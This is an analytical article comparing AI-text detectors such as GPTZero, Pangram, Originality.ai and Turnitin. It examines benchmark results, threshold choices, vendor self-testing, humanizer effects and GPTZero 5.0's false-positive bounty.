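Nobody knows how many of the recent authors used AI, so the 8.9% is not an error rate. In the middle row, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent rewritten abstracts that GPTZero flagged only from 49.4% to 48.2%. Few of these abstracts had scores in that range, so a school could not solve the problem by choosing a slightly stricter threshold.

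Karr and colleagues call these rewrites light edits and use them to represent the help that many guidelines allow. But their prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract sound "better and more human-like" and to change at least something. They acknowledge that this allows more than grammar correction, and they did not measure how much of the wording changed. They give the version of Pangram they tested but not the version of GPTZero.

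GPTZero flagged 37.6% of the older rewrites as AI text and did not flag the other 62.4%. Its error rate on them is 62.4% if a tester labels the rewrites as AI text, and 37.6% if the tester labels them as human work with permitted help. Further measurement cannot show which label is right.

Institutions disagree about the label too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, while ICLR, a similar conference, let its 2026 reviewers use them to polish their own text. The researchers told several models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of peer reviews from 2017 or earlier without changing the content. On the harder part of their data, GPTZero labelled 3.4% of the polished reviews "AI" and 10.5% "human", which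 leaves about 86% as "mixed".

"Mixed" is a fair description of a polished review, but how a conference should treat that verdict depends on its rules. Under ICML's ban, "AI" and "mixed" would both be correct flags, and GPTZero would miss only the 10.5% of reviews it labeled human. Under ICLR's rule, the conference would have to ignore "mixed" verdicts, and the 3.4% labeled "AI" would be false accusations. That rate ranged from 1.3% for reviews polished by GPT-5 to 9.2% for those polished by Qwen-3-30B. The overall 3.4% is far below the 38% to 49% for abstracts, probably because Saha and colleagues asked for lighter edits and used GPTZero's labels instead of a score.

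Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, set out the disagreement formally. They trace each word to a person, an AI or a mixture of the two, and one of their definitions then makes a document AI-generated if:

(words from the AI) / (all words) ≥ τ

Someone has to choose the limit τ, which is separate from a detector's threshold. A 400-word essay with 120 words from an AI has a ratio of 30%, so it counts as AI-generated if τ is 20% and as human if τ is 50%. Words that a person wrote and an AI corrected count as mixed, so they don't raise the ratio. An essay made up entirely of such words would be human under this definition, whereas Adam and Cui's benchmark for GPTZero classifies polished essays as AI.

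Dycke and colleagues describe six other definitions. One depends on what the writer asked the AI to do, so the same sentence could be acceptable if the writer asked for grammar help but not if the writer asked for an argument. A detector that has only the finished text cannot apply that rule. To study such cases, the researchers recorded every edit and prompt as 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, most with an AI's help. They found that detectors often performed well under some definitions but not under others.

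Some developers now train detectors to recognise polished text as a separate class, as *SnapJudge* (2026) does for scientific papers. This would help an institution that permits polishing, as long as the polishing doesn't change the content. But Saha and colleagues found that models polishing peer reviews tended to add points the reviewer had never made when the prompt included the paper under review or set a generous word limit.

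## Ranking GPTZero against Turnitin, Originality.ai and Pangram

Originality.ai and GPTZero have both used RAID to call their own detector the most accurate. Each company had a real result to cite, but the two results differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| AI text caught | 85% | 95.7% |
| False-positive rate allowed | 5% | 1% |
| Product version | 2.0 Standard, since retired | Not stated |
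| Date of the result | 2024 | Late 2025 or after |

*Originality.ai is the Most Accurate AI Detector According to an Extensive Study*, by Originality.ai founder Gillham, relies on the original 2024 RAID paper. It calls the detector's 85% score "accuracy", though the figure is recall, the share of AI-written texts it caught. GPTZero relies on a later RAID run, and found that its recall in that run rose above 99% when discontinued models such as GPT-3.5 were excluded. In the 2024 paper, GPTZero caught only 66.5% of AI-written texts, even with a looser false positive limit of 5%.

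The two claims apply to different conditions. Gillham concedes that Originality.ai led only until the false-positive rate got near 1%, which is where GPTZero now claims its lead. GPTZero also had an advantage because the benchmark had already been public for over a year. It says it does not prioritise "some of the domains and LLMs from RAID" in training, which suggests that it does train on material like the rest. GPTZero came second in its own table, behind SpeedAI, a detector aimed at the Chinese market. It calls itself the "most accurate commercial AI detector" in the headline, but limits the claim to North America in the text beneath.

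### Tests by the companies themselves

Barlow and Napier, in *GPTZero vs Copyleaks vs Originality*, report a GPTZero benchmark of 3,000 texts, half of them human:

| | False-positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.24% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Copyleaks | 5.26% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| Originality.ai | 4.79% | 70.8% | 83.0% |

Most of Originality.ai's shortfall came from a few new models. It detected 98.6% of the text from GPT-4o mini but only 31.7% from GPT-5 and 7.3% from GPT-5 mini, so its overall recall depends heavily on how many texts each model contributed.

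The Copyleaks row has a worse problem. Barlow and Napier also list recall for each of 15 models, and the highest for Copyleaks is 77.7%. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the overall 86.9% must be wrong or include texts missing from the breakdown.

Barlow and Napier reported that GPTZero caught 100% of GPT-5's text, but Pangram found the opposite. It ran ten GPT-5 texts through both products and reported that its own detector caught all ten, while GPTZero labeled every one human. Ten texts is a small sample, but a detector with a recall above about 26% would be unlikely to miss all of them, so sampling error alone can't explain the difference. GPTZero may have updated its detector between the tests, and the companies also used different prompts.

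### How the threshold reorders the products

Jabarian and Imas, neither of whom sells a detector, ran a much larger comparison in 2025. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one of similar length on the same topic, for a total of 7,968 AI passages. They scored all the passages with Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an old open-source detector that flagged 95% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5.

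They set the threshold in several ways. One was to use the same number for every product. Another was to tune it, for each product and genre, to the value that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate. They also capped the false-positive rate, much as the RAID team did, and looked for the threshold that caught the most AI text within the cap. The table gives the share of AI passages missed, averaged over the four models:

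| Rule for the threshold | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 18.7% |
| False positives capped at 0.5% | 0.2% | 100% | 10.2% |
| False positives capped at 1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| False positives capped at 5% | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

GPTZero comes first, last, second and third in turn, on the same passages.

Originality.ai's results vary because its scores run low on some kinds of text. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages, while GPTZero missed no more than 3% of any model's. Half of the passages are novel excerpts, and Originality.ai gave Opus's an average score of only about 0.4. But it scored human novels close to zero, so a threshold of 0.0032 separated the two almost perfectly. With tuned thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of any model's text in any genre, compared with 7% for GPTZero and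 2% for Pangram. These tuned figures overstate all three products' accuracy, since the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. A customer would need a labelled sample of each genre to tune thresholds this way.

GPTZero wrongly flagged 14 human passages, or 0.7%, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. Meeting a 0.5% cap on false positives required a threshold above every score, so GPTZero flagged nothing. The 100% miss rate in the table is a result of these coarse scores and doesn't mean that GPTZero failed to recognise the AI text.

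The same coarseness lowers GPTZero on another measure, AUROC, the probability that a random AI passage scores higher than a random human one. If a detector gives only scores of 0 and 1 and ties count as half, then:

AUROC = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

For restaurant reviews written by Gemini, GPTZero had a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The formula therefore gives 0.96, the same figure Jabarian and Imas report. Originality.ai scored 0.992 on the same reviews. Part of that lead comes from Originality.ai's finer scores, which help customers who set thresholds but are of little use to those who read only the verdict.

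Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram first, and for a school they are probably right, because Pangram flagged no human passage at a threshold of 0.5. Pangram (2025) quotes their sentence that it "dominates the other detectors across all thresholds", but in the paper that sentence is about false positives. When false positives and missed AI text are counted together, GPTZero made fewer errors at 0.5, about 123 compared with about 153 for Pangram, all of which were missed AI text. At 0.1, Pangram made fewer, about 76 compared with about 122 for GPTZero.

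### Very short and humanized text

All the products did worse on short passages. GPTZero missed 2% to 16% of the passages under 50 words, depending on the model that wrote them, and Pangram missed 1% to 4%. Originality.ai gave no score for some of them. These results matter less now, since Pangram no longer classifies texts that short and GPTZero's website requires at least 250 characters.

The detectors differed much more on humanized text. Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT and scored the output. GPTZero's miss rate ranged from 26% to 77%, and was at least 50% in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and genre. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and Pangram at most 5%. GPTZero's miss rates may be somewhat inflated if the researchers kept their tuned thresholds, which for blogs, novels and résumés required a GPTZero score of 1.

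GPTZero's own test reverses the order. Adam and Cui used 1,000 AI texts altered by paraphrasing or by one of more than 12 humanizers, and report a recall of 91.8% for GPTZero and 68.1% for Pangram 3.2. They say GPTZero attacked its own detector and trained it on altered texts. That is a sensible way to improve a product, but it gives GPTZero an advantage if the test set contains the same kinds of alteration. The results also depend heavily on the product version. GPTZero reports a recall of 49.75% for Pangram 3.1 on this benchmark, so one minor update added 18 points.

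### GPTZero's objection to the Chicago study

GPTZero says that Jabarian and Imas should not have used the field average_generated_prob, which is the average of the AI probabilities of the individual sentences. A document with 12 sentences at 1 and 8 at 0 would score 0.6 by that measure, but that is not the probability that an AI wrote the document. GPTZero says that testers should use the document's own probabilities or its predicted label. The appendix by Jabarian and Imas confirms that they used the sentence average.

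Whether it changed the result is another matter. GPTZero re-ran the test with its predicted label and published these figures:

| | Human passages flagged | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1 | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Pangram | 1 | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Originality.ai | 2 | 81.3% | 85.0% |

In its re-run, GPTZero changed the model and the scoring as well as the output field. It used a model from December 2025, months after the original study. It also counted "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" as AI, which can only raise recall. GPTZero did not report results using the original model's document labels for the same passages, which would be needed to isolate the effect of changing the field.

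The original data suggest that the choice of field made little difference. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changed GPTZero's verdict on only one or two of the 7,968 AI passages, so the sentence averages must have been near 0 or 1 for almost all of them. A document probability would usually have given the same verdict. The 14 false positives could be an exception, because GPTZero changes low-confidence "AI" labels to "human" before a user sees them. The newer model is still the more likely reason for most of the improvement.

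The comparison with rivals also looks uneven, because GPTZero seems to have tested its new model against their old results. Originality.ai's recall and false-positive rate in the re-run match those from the original study at a threshold of 0.5, and GPTZero describes Pangram's labels as they stood when the dataset was collected. GPTZero also says it had only 6,879 of 9,960 results for Originality.ai. The error counts and percentages in its table imply about 9,140, which would still be an incomplete set.

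Neither Pangram nor the two researchers appear to have answered the objection publicly. In a September 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Imas say they estimated thresholds because the companies do not disclose theirs. That is a fair reason to vary the threshold, but they could also have reported each product's own verdict, which is what most customers act on.

### Where Turnitin fits

Turnitin appears in none of these comparisons, and results for other products cannot be combined to rank it. Adam and Cui call it "impossible" to evaluate because only educators can use it, but many independent testers work at universities. Turnitin came first when Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested it alongside GPTZero, but they used 54 texts in spring 2023, before GPTZero replaced its method. The 2% and 8% error rates that Tian and colleagues give for Turnitin are nearly as old and come from a competitor.

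A university that already pays for Turnitin is better placed than GPTZero to compare the two products. It could run both on essays its students wrote before ChatGPT and on AI-generated essays for the same assignments, and record the date and score for each text.

### Comparisons made for other purposes

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors for a study of why chat models write as they do, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They used human text and text from eight small open models, with a threshold of 0.5 for the commercial products. Pangram's average accuracy was 98.2%, GPTZero's 90.9% and Originality.ai's 89.7%.

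Pangram is clearly first, but second place depends on how the five genres are averaged. The published averages don't weight them equally, and the figures match exactly if scientific abstracts were scored for only one of the eight models. GPTZero got 60% of the abstracts right and Originality.ai 80%. If every genre had the same weight, Originality.ai would average 88.0% and GPTZero 85.5%. On college essays, the genre most relevant to teachers, GPTZero scored 99.4% and Originality.ai 95.0%. Few students use models this small, so the results may not apply to the chatbots they do use.

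*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. At least three of the co-authors work for Pangram. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. Pangram alone flagged 108 of these as AI, and GPTZero alone flagged the other 10.

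Nobody knows which articles were written by AI, so the disagreements can't be scored, and both detectors could be wrong where they agree. GPTZero missed 108 of 500 AI articles (22%) if Pangram was right every time, but those 108 were Pangram's false positives if GPTZero was right. The first explanation is more plausible because Pangram had low false-positive rates in other tests, though some of the articles may have been partly AI-written.

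The published agreement rate of 88.2% also applies only to this balanced sample. Pangram labelled 91% of the full collection human and 5% AI, and at those proportions the two products would give the same label to about 97% of the articles.

### GPTZero 5.0 and its bounty

GPTZero released version 5.0 in November 2026. The company says it was the most accurate detector on 9 of 11 major benchmarks and its false-positive rate is below 1 in 50,000 for essay-length texts.

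Napier's table in *GPTZero vs Pangram* doesn't quite support the first claim. It compares GPTZero 5.0b with Pangram 4 on 11 benchmarks, and GPTZero leads on eight and ties on three. One lead is 100.00% against 99.99%, and the largest is 4.5 points, on Sem-Detect. Outsiders assembled the texts, but GPTZero ran the tests and picked the measure for each, so this is still a vendor's test of its own product. On the passages from Jabarian and Imas, both products now catch 100% of the unaltered AI text at a 1% false-positive rate, so those passages can no longer show which is better at that setting.

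The 1 in 50,000 rate applies to texts over 300 words. For all human texts, Napier gives a rate of about 1 in 4,000. By the 3/n rule, a test with no false flags would need about 150,000 independent human texts to support the 1 in 50,000 rate. GPTZero's 10,402 student essays and 13,461 texts by non-native writers were all correctly classified. Together they would support a bound of about 1 in 8,000, but only if the two sets don't overlap.

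GPTZero offers $1,000 to the first person to find a false positive of at least 750 words, and $100 for each accepted example of at least 300 words that has been published. It excludes machine translation, repeated phrases and other "trick passages".

An accepted claim would prove that the error rate is above zero, but it would not show how far above, because nobody counts the texts that people tried without success. People will also search where they expect mistakes, so the texts they find would not be a random sample of human writing.

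A lack of bounty claims is hard to interpret too. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, someone would have to check about 35,000 random texts for an even chance of finding one false positive. Jabarian and Imas put GPTZero's 2025 price at 5.7 cents for a typical news article, so $100 would pay for about 1,750 checks. A random search would pay for itself only if GPTZero wrongly flagged more than one article in 1,750, almost 30 times its claimed rate. Free credits for researchers lower the cost, and a writer who already knows of a false flag doesn't need to search. As of 20 November 2026, about two weeks after the release of version 5.0b, GPTZero's bounty page listed no awards.
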